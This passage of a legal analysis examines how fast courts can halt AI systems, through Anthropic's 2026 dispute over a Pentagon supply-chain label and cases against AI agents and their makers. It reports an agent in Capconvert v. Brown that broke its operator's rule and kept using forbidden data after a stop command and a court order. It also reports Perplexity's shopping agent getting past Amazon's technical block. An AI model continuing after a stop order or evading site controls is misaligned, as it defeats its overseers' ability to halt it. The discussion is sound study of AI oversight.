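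Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic had to keep serving the department for up to six months.

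The formal letters reached Anthropic on March 4. Hegseth had applied the label under two statutes, section 3252 of Title 10 and section 4713 of Title 41. Parloff (2026) explains in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* that challenges under section 4713 have to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic took its other claims to a trial court in San Francisco.

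| Date in 2026 | Days since the first order | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 10 | Lawsuit and request for a TRO | Petition |
| March 10 | 11 | 21-minute conference | |
| March 11 | 12 | | Emergency request for a stay |
| March 24 | 25 | Hearing | |
| March 26 | 27 | Preliminary injunction, delayed for seven days | |
| April 2 | 34 | Injunction takes effect; government appeals | |
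| April 8 | 40 | | Stay refused, faster timetable granted |
| May 19 | 81 | | Argument |
| August 27 | 181 | Final judgment for Anthropic | |
| September 25 | 210 | | 2-1 ruling for the government |
| October 13 | 228 | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

### San Francisco: why a TRO request led to a hearing two weeks later

No judge was involved for the first ten days, which Anthropic used to prepare six sworn declarations and 27 exhibits. It did not have the formal letters for the first five of those days. Several agencies acted much faster. On February 27, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. Even a ruling within an hour of the filing would have come too late to prevent these cutoffs, though a judge could have ordered the agencies to reverse them.

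Anthropic asked Lin for a TRO, a preliminary injunction or a stay of the department's decision. Lin called both sides to a video conference the next afternoon and scheduled a preliminary injunction hearing for March 24. The government had a week to respond, and Anthropic had three more days to reply.

The docket records no reason for skipping the TRO, but some are plausible. The government's lawyers were ready to take part, so Lin had no reason to rule without hearing them. The harm to Anthropic was building up over weeks, and she would have needed a fuller hearing soon anyway. She could still have granted a TRO for the time before the March 24 hearing, since one issued on March 10 would normally have lasted until that day.

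Customers and partners lost confidence in Anthropic while it waited for the injunction. Defense contractors were reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many were looking for a way to drop it. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's measures. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

But the two weeks also improved the evidence. On March 17 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said in a sworn declaration that the company was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A judge who had to rule that night might well have left the label in place. Anthropic had answered by March 20. In his next declaration, on March 24, Michael dropped the claim, which had been the most alarming part of the government's case, and discussed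 only the risk from updates to the model.

Lin granted the preliminary injunction on March 26. She found that Anthropic would probably succeed in showing that the government had punished it for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. The injunction barred the government from enforcing the president's order, Hegseth's announcement or the section 3252 label, but the department could still stop using Claude by lawful means.

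Lin delayed the injunction for seven days so that the government could ask the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, for an emergency stay. The government appealed on April 2 but never asked for a stay. The delay lengthened Anthropic's wait from 27 days to 34. When Lin made the injunction permanent in August, she refused another seven-day delay, noting that the government had complied for five months without identifying any resulting harm.

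### Washington: a refusal, then a faster timetable that slowed down

Anthropic filed its emergency request in Washington late on March 11, two days after its petition. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the date of each step. The judges called for a response two days after the request, the government filed it six days later, and Anthropic replied four days after that. The remaining 16 of the 28 days passed after the last brief.

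Anthropic had to write its request without seeing the department's reasons. Anthropic (2026) told the court in a later brief that the section 4713 determination was dated March 3 but reached the company only on March 19. The government's response was due the same day, so Anthropic had four days to deal with both.

The D.C. Circuit (2026) called the legal questions novel and difficult and did not decide who was likely to win. It refused the stay because Anthropic had not shown that the balance of harms favored it. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but thought this mattered less than forcing the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier "during an active military conflict". Lin's injunction suggests a partial way around this problem, since it lifted the label without obliging the department to use Claude. But the D.C. Circuit was also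 concerned about contractors using Claude on defense work, which a stay would have allowed unless the department found another way to stop them.

The judges did agree to speed up the rest of the case. They set a 35-day schedule for briefs that normally take about three months, and heard argument on May 19. Two days later they asked for more briefs, and both sides requested an extra week to write them. The court then added a second petition to the case, apparently about the department's refusal to reconsider, and ordered another round of briefs that ended on August 3. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would not have ordered that round.

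The judges ruled on September 25, 200 days after the petition. They heard argument 41 days after their April order and decided the case 129 days later. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, which found "ample support" for the label, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Henderson dissented.

By then the decision could have little effect on the Claude models already in military systems. A government lawyer had told Lin in July that the department would finish removing them by September 30, five days after the ruling. If Anthropic had won, it could have competed for new defense work, but it would probably have had to start again.

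On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would take the case in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Morse notes that the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

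### What "follow the court" would have meant

The two interim rulings reached opposite results but did not strictly contradict each other. Lin's injunction covered the section 3252 label and the two announcements of February 27, but not the section 4713 label, which stayed in force the whole time. How people could use Claude therefore depended on who they were and what the work was for.

| Who | February 27 to April 1 | From April 2 |
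|---|---|---|
| A civilian agency | Had to stop using Claude, at once or within six months | Could use Claude or stop |
| A contractor using Claude on a defense contract | Had to stop | Still had to stop |
| A defense contractor using Claude only for other customers | Had to stop, if Hegseth's announcement was binding | Could use Claude |
| The Department of War | Could phase Claude out | Could phase Claude out |

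Hegseth's authority to ban all commercial activity was doubtful from the start, and the government later conceded that he had none. But a contractor who read his post on February 27 would have taken a risk by ignoring it.

The refusal on April 8 changed none of these duties, but it gave contractors reason to expect the section 4713 label to last for months. MeriTalk accurately reported that the ruling left "at least part" of the department's designation in place, but a contractor could not have learned from that description which part applied to its own work.

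Suppose a defense contractor had been running an AI agent on a military contract and had told it to follow the latest court order. On March 26 the agent would have found an injunction that "immediately" restrained the government, but a sentence near the end delayed it for a week. The agent would have gone back to work that day if it missed the sentence, or on April 2 if it noticed it. Either would have been a mistake, because the section 4713 label still applied to defense contracts. On April 8 the agent would have read the Washington ruling and stopped again.

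A better instruction would be to stop if any order in force forbids the task. The agent would then have stayed off the military contract throughout, while an agent at a civilian agency could have resumed on April 2 if the agency wanted it to. Someone would still have to work out which orders cover the task and when each takes effect, which could take a lawyer a day or more.

The rule also fails if one court orders an agent to stop and another orders it to continue. This did not happen to Anthropic, because neither court required anyone to use Claude. It could have happened if Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. One judge might then have enforced an order to supply Claude for every lawful use while another forbade some of those uses.

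Having two courts has also delayed a final answer. With Anthropic's agreement, the Ninth Circuit paused the government's appeal on April 27 to wait for the Washington case. As a result, it had still not reviewed Lin's injunction in October, six months after the appeal. Lin and the D.C. Circuit had by then reached opposite conclusions about much the same events, possibly in part because they applied different statutes. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and Lin found that Anthropic was not one. Anthropic complains that the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713 requires no evidence of hostility.

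If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin and the D.C. Circuit stands by its ruling, only the Supreme Court could resolve any conflict between them. Congress could avoid some of this delay by sending both kinds of challenge to the same court. Such a rule would have produced a single answer sooner in this case, but not necessarily a better one. If both challenges had gone to the D.C. Circuit in March, Anthropic might have had no relief while it waited.

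### Whether anyone could have switched Claude off

Michael originally justified the label by saying that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government produced no evidence that Anthropic could do so. Anthropic's witnesses said that once the company hands a model over to the department or a contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down that model. It also cannot see what the military asks Claude. The two limits on use were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The government did not dispute any of this and later said that real-time access was not its true concern.

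The department's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide new restrictions in an updated model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao raised a similar worry at the May argument, where Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". The concern is reasonable, because tests can miss a behavior that appears only in rare situations, but it doesn't justify acting within hours. Anthropic has to train any new model, and the department tests it and decides when to install it, so the department could have heard Anthropic's side before accepting another update.

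These facts would also have limited what an emergency court order could do. If a judge had ordered Anthropic to stop Claude on military systems, the company could not have complied, however quickly the order came. The judge would have had to order the department, or the contractors and cloud companies that ran the model, to stop it. In June, by contrast, Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it controlled users' access.

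The department planned to remove Claude over about seven months. It could probably have cut off access much sooner, since civilian agencies did so in a day, but it wanted time to install a replacement. The time needed to comply with an urgent order would therefore have depended mostly on how much disruption the judge was willing to impose on the military. An order to change Claude's behavior would have taken longer to carry out, because Anthropic would have had to train a new model and the department would have had to test it.

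### Was this too slow?

Both courts moved quickly by the usual standards of litigation. Lin granted a preliminary injunction in 17 days, compared with a median of 47 days in trade-secret cases. She reached final judgment in 171 days, while the median federal case takes 15.6 months. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to rule on the stay, close to the Supreme Court's recent averages for emergency requests.

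There is also little sign that anyone needed an answer within hours. Trump and Hegseth gave the military six months to phase out Claude. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal label, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Anthropic waited ten days to sue, and most of the harm it described was lost business. Lin concluded that the government had shown no urgency that would excuse it from hearing Anthropic first.

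The D.C. Circuit disagreed about the urgency and upheld the department's decision to apply the section 4713 label immediately on national-security grounds. But even if the department was right to act first, it could do so without a court, whereas Anthropic needed a judge. Because the company was losing customers, a ruling in 17 days was much more useful to it than one in 200 days.

The timetable would have been far too slow if the dispute had been about a particular military operation. If the department had decided to let Claude direct an autonomous weapon that night, Anthropic could not have seen the instructions, so it would have had nothing to put before a judge unless someone inside the department or one of its contractors told the company in time.

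## Court orders against AI agents and the companies behind them

Neither court in Anthropic's dispute ordered anyone to stop an AI system, so those cases are little help in judging how long a stop takes once a judge has signed the order. Four other cases are more useful. A marketing agency won a TRO against a former employee's AI agents, Amazon won an injunction against a shopping agent, and a woman persuaded a judge to keep an alleged stalker out of ChatGPT. In the fourth case, it was an AI company, xAI, that asked a judge to block a Minnesota law against AI "nudification", the making of fake nude images of real people.

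| Case | Event to lawsuit | Lawsuit to order | Order to actual stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Capconvert v. Brown* | About two weeks | Short, but the exact time is unclear | Unclear; the agent kept using the data after the TRO |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | About a year | 125 days | The agent never had to stop |
| *Doe v. OpenAI* | 1 day | 4 days | None; OpenAI had already suspended the accounts |
| *xAI v. Ellison* | 81 days | 4 days (TRO refused), 39 days (injunction refused) | None; Grok had changed before the second ruling |

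Amazon and xAI each waited longer to sue than the judge then took to rule. But the figures in the first column depend heavily on which event starts the count. Amazon's starts with the company's first reported warning, and Doe's with the alleged stalker's release from custody. Doe's figure would be 147 days instead of one if the count started with her complaint to OpenAI the previous November.

### An agent that kept running after the order

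Capconvert, a search marketing agency, sued its former employee Benjamin Brown and his new company, Signyl, in federal court in Northern California. Capconvert alleged that Brown started building a competitor while still on its payroll and used its confidential information to develop Signyl's AI models.

The best clue to when the trouble began is a document in the court record that appears to be a prompt for an AI agent. According to the document, the agent broke its most important rule on February 26, 2026, and this "nearly destroyed Ben's career". Brown said he wanted to ensure that no agent opened a Capconvert file. Another bot disputed that any agent had opened one, according to Tushnet's *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* (2026). A judge who needs to know quickly what an agent did may therefore get contradictory answers from the software.

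Capconvert's case number suggests that it sued in about mid-March, since the court numbers cases in order. It got a temporary restraining order (TRO) soon afterwards. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) quotes the order, which barred Brown and Signyl from using Capconvert's information or any agent developed, trained or prompted with it.

Unlike the officials who let the deportation planes fly on, Brown says he tried to comply. He told the agent to "Stop working" and to "DISABLE ALL CRONS" (jobs that a computer starts automatically at set times). The agent kept using Capconvert's data. Brown blamed a "background process remaining alive" and described what was left as traces of the agent stopping work and auditing itself.

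This is technically plausible. Disabling scheduled jobs prevents new ones from starting but does not necessarily end those already running, and a typed instruction to stop may reach only one of several agents. Brown would have needed to find and end every running process, and to cancel the passwords and keys that let the agents open Capconvert's files. He couldn't safely have wiped his machines instead, because the TRO required a forensic examination of one of his devices.

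On July 28 a magistrate judge found that Brown had violated the TRO. The order barred him from using the agents at all, so it did not matter that the agent, not Brown, had opened the data. Brown also argued that he was only a layperson. The judge replied that someone who admits to lacking technical expertise should not offer a technical defense, and noted that there was no sign Brown had asked an expert whether his method would work.

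The judge was probably right to hold Brown responsible. Otherwise anyone could get around an order by typing "stop" and leaving the agent running. But the finding came at least nine weeks, and probably about four months, after the temporary restraining order, which was too late to help stop the agent. It is unclear how long the agent kept running.

A delay like this could easily outweigh everything the court saved by acting quickly. In the claims-agent example, the insurer stopped the agent half an hour after receiving the order, by which time it had made 5,000 disputed payments. If a background process had kept the agent paying for a full day after the order, the total would have been 4,750 + (24 × 500) = 16,750. An applicant might therefore do better to spend an extra hour before the hearing finding out how to shut the agent down, and to put those steps in the draft order.

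Using any agent built with Capconvert's information violated the TRO, so Capconvert avoided the common argument over whether an agent had opened a particular file after the order. An order worded this broadly can shut down a whole business, but that mattered little here because Signyl had no clients. When the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction on May 26, he asked "just how much would a preliminary injunction shut down?" The same wording would do much more damage to an insurer that uses related agents to pay thousands of legitimate claims.

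### An injunction that never took effect

Amazon's case is closer to the problem of conflicting orders, because a user had told an AI agent to do something that the website's owner had forbidden. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay out of password-protected parts of the site. The Assistant did not identify itself, and it entered those parts of the site.

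Amazon first tried to stop Perplexity's AI shopping agent without going to court. Rallies' *Amazon Wins Injunction Blocking AI Shopping Agent, Orders Customer Data Deletion* reports that Amazon warned Perplexity five times, starting in November 2024. Amazon installed a technical block in August 2025, but Perplexity got around it within 24 hours with an update. Amazon sued on November 4.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected there and certify that it had complied. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, she refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to ask the appeals court to do so.

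Perplexity appealed the next day and requested an emergency stay later that week (MediaPost, *Court Temporarily Lifts Order Banning Perplexity From Amazon*). On Monday, March 16, the Ninth Circuit granted an administrative stay. The injunction would have taken effect the next day (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). The court later extended the stay pending its decision on the appeal (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

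Amazon waited four months for an order that the appeals court suspended within days. As with Lin's injunction, an agent that overlooked the seven-day delay would have complied too soon. The pause mattered more for the data, because Perplexity could have switched the Assistant back on after winning its appeal but could not have recovered information it had destroyed. A judge who orders an AI company to stop an activity and delete data might sensibly delay only the deletion.

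On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization. The judges held that it was the shopper who accessed Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool.

They based this conclusion on how the Assistant works. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers.

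The court put the user's instruction ahead of the website's, but its ruling was narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) quotes the court as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Amazon can still try to enforce its terms of service as a contract. A company whose own servers log in to the website might also lose, even if its users had asked for the same purchase.

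Chesney had followed a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, under which a website can block another company's service even when users have shared their passwords with it. McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service*, criticized the ruling in March for ignoring how Comet differs from Power Ventures, which had copied Facebook users' information into a competing service. A Comet user is still shopping on Amazon and has only delegated some of the work. McCarthy accepts that websites have a real interest in preventing fraud and knowing which visitors are bots, but thinks Chesney should have weighed this against consumers' interest in using an agent. The appeals court did consider consumers' interest, and found that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

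Chesney had four months, far longer than the judges in the deportation cases, so haste did not cause the reversal. The question was new, and the earlier cases could be read two ways. Law360 reports that one appeals judge was still worried at the June argument about "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction. An operator must obey a fast order for now, but when the law is this uncertain, the order is a poor guide to who will win.

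If the injunction had taken effect, Perplexity could probably have complied quickly. The Assistant depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so the company could have stopped sending them for Amazon pages without changing anything on users' computers. It had also released an update within a day in August 2025. Checking compliance would have been harder for Amazon, which said it could not tell the Assistant's visits from a person's. Chesney's demand for a certificate would have helped a little, but Amazon would still have had to rely on Perplexity's word.

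On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10. In the 310 days between Amazon's lawsuit and that refusal, no court order had kept the Assistant off Amazon's site.

### A user cut off without a hearing

In *Doe v. OpenAI*, the company stopped first, and the judge then barred it from reversing that decision. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. She also says he used it to encode a death threat. Police arrested him in January 2026 on felony charges that included making bomb threats, and a court found him mentally incompetent.

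On April 8 a court ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility. Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI that day. They sued on April 9, and OpenAI agreed later that day to suspend his accounts while it reviewed the matter. Her law firm also asked for a court order in Edelson's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), filed on Friday, April 10. Judge Harold Kahn granted one at a hearing on Monday, April 13, keeping the accounts suspended until May 6.

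Doe had good reason to want more than OpenAI's promise. By her account, OpenAI had banned the man in August 2025 after its safety systems flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. It upheld the ban when he appealed, then restored his access the next day and apologized for the inconvenience. She reported him in November. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she saw no sign that it did anything. For the next 23 days, the order barred OpenAI from restoring his access as it had in August.

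Four days from lawsuit to order is quick, especially since two of them fell on a weekend. State courts can move even faster when a request is plainly weak. In March 2026 a man asked a Vermont court to stop OpenAI from altering its AI model, and the judge refused a day later (Vermont Superior Court, *Entry Regarding Motion*, 2026).

The man whose accounts Kahn froze was not a party to Doe's lawsuit, and nobody spoke for him at the hearing. OpenAI did argue that the order might violate his First Amendment right to free speech, citing a 2017 Supreme Court decision against a broad ban on using social media. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, takes this objection seriously because OpenAI may choose to close an account, but a court, as part of the government, must respect the user's rights. Volokh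 thinks such an order may be justifiable in an emergency, especially after another court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously unwell.

A judge who hears only one side can miss another explanation for the evidence. Doe's lawyers listed a ChatGPT conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" among the signs that the man was planning violence. After reading the exhibits, Volokh suspects that the conversation was about the man's theory that a mother's sleep apnea can deprive a fetus of oxygen. This seems likely, because the man believed he had cured sleep apnea. It would not have accounted for the threats, but a lawyer for him could have quickly pointed it out.

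Kahn's order still looks reasonable. It removed a tool that, according to Doe, the man had used to threaten her, and if she was wrong, he lost the use of one chatbot for about three weeks. It may not have protected her much, though, because an order against OpenAI did not stop him from using another company's chatbot. Doe had also asked for his chat logs and for warnings to other possible victims, which might have protected her better, but reports of the order mention only the suspension.

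An order to stop a business's agent could affect many more people who are not in court. If a developer persuaded a judge to halt the claims agent, the insurer would be there to object, but its policyholders would not. The judge could at least require the insurer to tell them about the order and how to challenge it. Kahn could likewise have required OpenAI to email the man a copy of the order, so that he could ask for a hearing before May 6.

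### A deadline the company knew about

Minnesota's nudification law was a response to tools like Grok, which had flooded X with sexualized images that winter. The legislature passed it with one vote against, and the governor signed it on May 7, 2026, to take effect on August 1. That gave xAI 86 days to ask a judge to block it. The company sued on July 27 and filed its emergency motion on July 29.

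Two days later, just before the law took effect, Judge Donovan Frank refused a TRO (*Order*, 2026). He said that waiting nearly three months suggested the harm was not immediate. He had asked both sides to agree on a temporary arrangement so that he could hear the case on the normal schedule, but they could not. He gave the state until August 12 to respond and set a hearing for August 19.

Frank refused a preliminary injunction on September 4, 37 days after the motion and 34 days after the law took effect. He held that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" and again counted the delay against xAI, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Companies that break the law can face fines, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026)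 notes.

xAI could almost certainly have had a ruling before August 1. If it had filed its motion the day after the governor signed the law, and the judge had again taken 37 days, the answer would have come in mid-June, about seven weeks before the deadline. Even a motion in the third week of June would have left enough time. Without a deadline a few days away, Frank might have worked more slowly, but he would have had nearly three months.

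A company that fears harm may still delay, because it needs time to work out whether it can comply and may prefer to negotiate first. But 81 days is hard to explain by preparation alone, since Anthropic needed only ten days to prepare its case against the Department of War. A ruling from the appeals court above Frank also supports his view. In February 2026, the Eighth Circuit held that a Minnesota legislator who waited 16 months to seek an injunction against the state's ban on election deepfakes had waited too long, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

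Under this rule, a company that spends two months trying to settle a dispute may lose its chance of an emergency order. A developer and an operator could avoid this by agreeing in writing that neither will hold the time spent negotiating against the other. They could also agree on what the agent will do in the meantime, which is roughly what Frank asked xAI and the state to do.

The law restricted Grok without court action. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the chatbot had changed in Minnesota before the September ruling. Like Anthropic with Fable 5, xAI had to choose between complying and risking fines while it waited, but xAI had months to prepare rather than hours.

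Some correction orders could come with the same kind of notice. The agency that wants a human to check every claim above $10,000 could announce the rule 60 days ahead, and the insurer could then challenge it before changing anything. A developer that plans to retire an old model could give the same notice. Notice is much harder to give when the developer has just found a fault that causes 500 bad payments an hour, because a 60-day wait would allow 720,000 of them.

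## Faster procedures, and acting first with a judge afterwards

A developer that has just found a fault in a running agent cannot wait through months of notice, and even an ordinary TRO may take days. Some legal systems have faster procedures. Some of these require a judge to decide sooner, some let a party file its defense before anyone sues, and one lets an official act immediately and go to a judge within a week. Nobody designed these procedures for AI agents, but most would at least partly fit the dispute between the developer, the insurer and the federal agency over the claims agent.

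| Procedure | Who decides | Time | Could it bind the developer and the insurer? | Could it bind the agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian election removal order | An electoral judge | One or two hours to comply | Yes, if a similar law covered them | No |
| German or Unified Patent Court injunction | Civil or patent judges | Sometimes the same day | Yes | No |
| Singapore emergency arbitration | A private arbitrator | Up to 24 hours to appoint, then 24 to rule | Only if their contract provides for it | Almost never |
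| English out-of-hours application | A High Court judge | Hours, with no fixed limit | Yes | Yes, through judicial review |
| US emergency surveillance | The Attorney General, then a judge | Immediate, with an application within seven days | Yes, if a similar law covered them | The government would be the one acting |

### One-hour removal orders in Brazil

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court runs the country's elections and judges disputes about them. Ten days before the 2022 presidential runoff, it adopted Resolution 23.714, which lets it order online platforms to remove known falsehoods about the electoral process. A platform must comply within two hours of receiving the order, or within one hour during the period from two days before the vote until three days after it. The fine for each further hour is 100,000 to 150,000 reais (roughly $19,000 to $29,000 at the time). The court's rules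 for the 2026 election again set deadlines of one or two hours.

These deadlines limit only the compliance lag. Someone still has to notice and report the post, and a judge has to rule, before the hour begins. The judge can usually be quick, because the post is most of the evidence and the court decided before the campaign what platforms may not carry, such as false claims about voting machines. The court's president can also extend a ruling by the full court to identical posts elsewhere without a new case.

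Appeals under Brazilian election law are also fast. In an ordinary complaint about campaign material, the accused has two days to respond, the judge then has one day to rule, and the loser has one day to appeal. A platform can restore a post that a judge wrongly removed, but this is little use to a candidate once people have voted. Brazil's prosecutor general challenged the resolution as an excessive use of the court's power, but the Supreme Court refused to suspend it. The electoral court treats such short deadlines as exceptional, and its general rules for online campaigning normally give a platform at least 24 hours.

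A similar rule might have helped with the Grok images, which were public and easy to judge on sight. But an order that lists web addresses works much better against one viral post than against 200,000 new images a day, and the power to extend a ruling to identical posts would not cover images that all differ.

The claims agent is a harder case because the parties disagree about whether there is a fault. A judge could rule within an hour only if the parties had settled most of the argument beforehand. For example, the contract might require the insurer to stop the agent whenever an outside auditor found mistakes in more than 2% of a random sample of payments. The judge would then need to check only the auditor's figure. If the insurer had one hour to obey, the agent would make at most 500 more disputed payments after the order. The ruling would settle the dispute between the two companies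 but not the agency's demand, unless the agency had also agreed to the test.

### Defense briefs filed in advance

German courts can grant an urgent injunction without a hearing, sometimes on the day of the request. A sworn statement and documents that make the claim credible are enough, without full proof. To reduce the risk of hearing only one side, German law lets anyone who expects an application against them file a defense brief (*Schutzschrift*) in advance. Under section 945a of the Code of Civil Procedure, the brief stays in a central electronic register for six months and counts as filed with every ordinary civil court in the country.

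The Unified Patent Court, which hears patent cases for 18 EU countries, has a similar system. In June 2023 the electric-bike maker myStromer asked the court's Düsseldorf judges to stop a rival, Revolt Zycling, from showing certain bikes at a trade fair that was already under way. The judges granted the injunction the same day. Revolt had already filed a defense brief, so the judges were able to read its arguments before ruling without waiting for a reply.

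Germany's Constitutional Court has limited judges' power to issue emergency orders without hearing the other side. In two decisions of September 30, 2018, both about press reports, it held that a judge may skip the oral hearing but must normally let the other side respond in some form before ruling. A reply to the applicant's warning letter can be enough if the letter made the same demands as the later application and the judge sees the reply. Judges also may not privately advise the applicant on how to improve a weak request. The court applied the same principle to business disputes in 2020. Judges may still rule without hearing the other side when a warning would defeat the purpose of the order, such as when the other side might hide assets before they are seized.

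A judge can email the other side and give it two hours to respond. This is a better compromise than either position in *A.A.R.P.*, where the justices argued over whether to wait for the government's response. If the developer had sent the insurer a warning letter at noon and received a reply at two, the judge could rule that afternoon.

A restrained party can object to the injunction and get a full oral hearing in the same court. If the injunction turns out to have been unjustified from the start, section 945 makes the applicant pay for the resulting loss, even if it acted in good faith. In the United States, a wrongly restrained party can usually recover no more than the amount of the bond. The German rule would give the developer a strong reason to test its suspicion before asking a judge to halt the claims agent. It might also discourage a developer that is only 60% sure of a serious fault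 from applying, which is a drawback if the public would bear most of the harm.

A defense brief would help less in an AI dispute than in a patent one, because an insurer can't rebut a fault that nobody has found yet, while a bike maker knows which patent its rival is likely to rely on. The insurer could still tell the judge who depends on the agent, what would happen if payments stopped, how long a safe shutdown takes, and which engineer to call at night. The developer could describe how to stop the agent completely, which might have helped in *Capconvert*. These facts rarely change within six months, and they take hours to collect in an emergency.

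In Germany, a company challenges most government orders in an administrative court rather than an ordinary civil court. An objection normally suspends the order automatically, unless the authority demands immediate enforcement and gives written reasons. The company can then ask a judge to restore the suspension. An agency that believed an AI agent was dangerous would surely demand immediate enforcement, so the insurer would have to obey while the judge decided. But the agency would have to give reasons for the urgency straight away, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic hardly did.

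### Emergency arbitrators

Companies can also agree in their contract to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge. An arbitration panel normally takes weeks to form, so most large arbitration centers now offer an emergency arbitrator who can act until the panel is in place. Under the Singapore International Arbitration Centre's 2025 rules, which are among the fastest, the center aims to appoint one within 24 hours of accepting a request. The applicant can ask for a preliminary order without telling the other side, and the arbitrator must decide within another 24 hours.

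If the arbitrator grants the order, the applicant has 12 hours to send it and the case papers to the other side, which can then respond. The preliminary order expires after 14 days. The emergency arbitrator is supposed to rule on the request for a longer-lasting order within 14 days of appointment, and the full panel can later change or cancel that ruling. The arbitrator has only the evidence the parties can produce in time. The parties can choose an arbitrator who understands software.

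Even in two days, the claims agent would make 24,000 disputed payments. Arbitration also binds only those who agreed to it, who in this case would be the developer and the insurer. It would not bind the federal agency, the policyholders, or a cloud company that hosts the agent, unless they had agreed too. Governments accept arbitration in some contracts and investment treaties, but they rarely agree to let an arbitrator overrule a safety regulator.

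An arbitrator also can't fine or jail anyone for contempt, so if one party ignores the order, the other has to go to court. This happened to Amazon in India. Amazon said its contract barred the retailer Future Retail from selling its business to a rival, Reliance. On October 25, 2020, about three weeks after Amazon started the case, a Singapore emergency arbitrator ordered Future to halt the sale. Future treated the order as invalid. India's Supreme Court held that it was enforceable on August 6, 2021, 285 days after the arbitrator issued it. By early 2022, Reliance had begun taking over hundreds of Future's stores separately from the sale, after Future fell behind on the rent.

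A developer and an operator could avoid some of this by building a way to suspend the agent into the software as well as the contract. They might agree that the developer can suspend the agent's access for 48 hours while an emergency arbitrator considers the dispute, and that access returns automatically if the arbitrator rejects the developer's request. Carrying out the order would then require little cooperation from the losing side. This only works if the developer controls access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 but not with Claude on military systems.

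### England's duty judge

A High Court judge is on duty in England at all hours. In an emergency, a lawyer calls the Royal Courts of Justice, staff connect the lawyer to the judge's clerk, and the judge can hear the application by phone. If there is no time to prepare sworn evidence, the lawyer can describe the facts, promise to file the evidence by the next working day, and get an order that night. The rules set no deadline for the ruling, but in practice the judge times it around the event at issue, such as a flight or a newspaper's print run.

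The safeguards are mostly duties on the applicant. Someone who asks for an order without telling the other side must tell the judge about facts and arguments in that side's favor, and a judge may cancel the order if the applicant leaves out something important. Applicants must usually also promise to pay for any loss the order causes if it proves to have been wrong. The judge sets another hearing, normally within a week or two, where both sides can argue.

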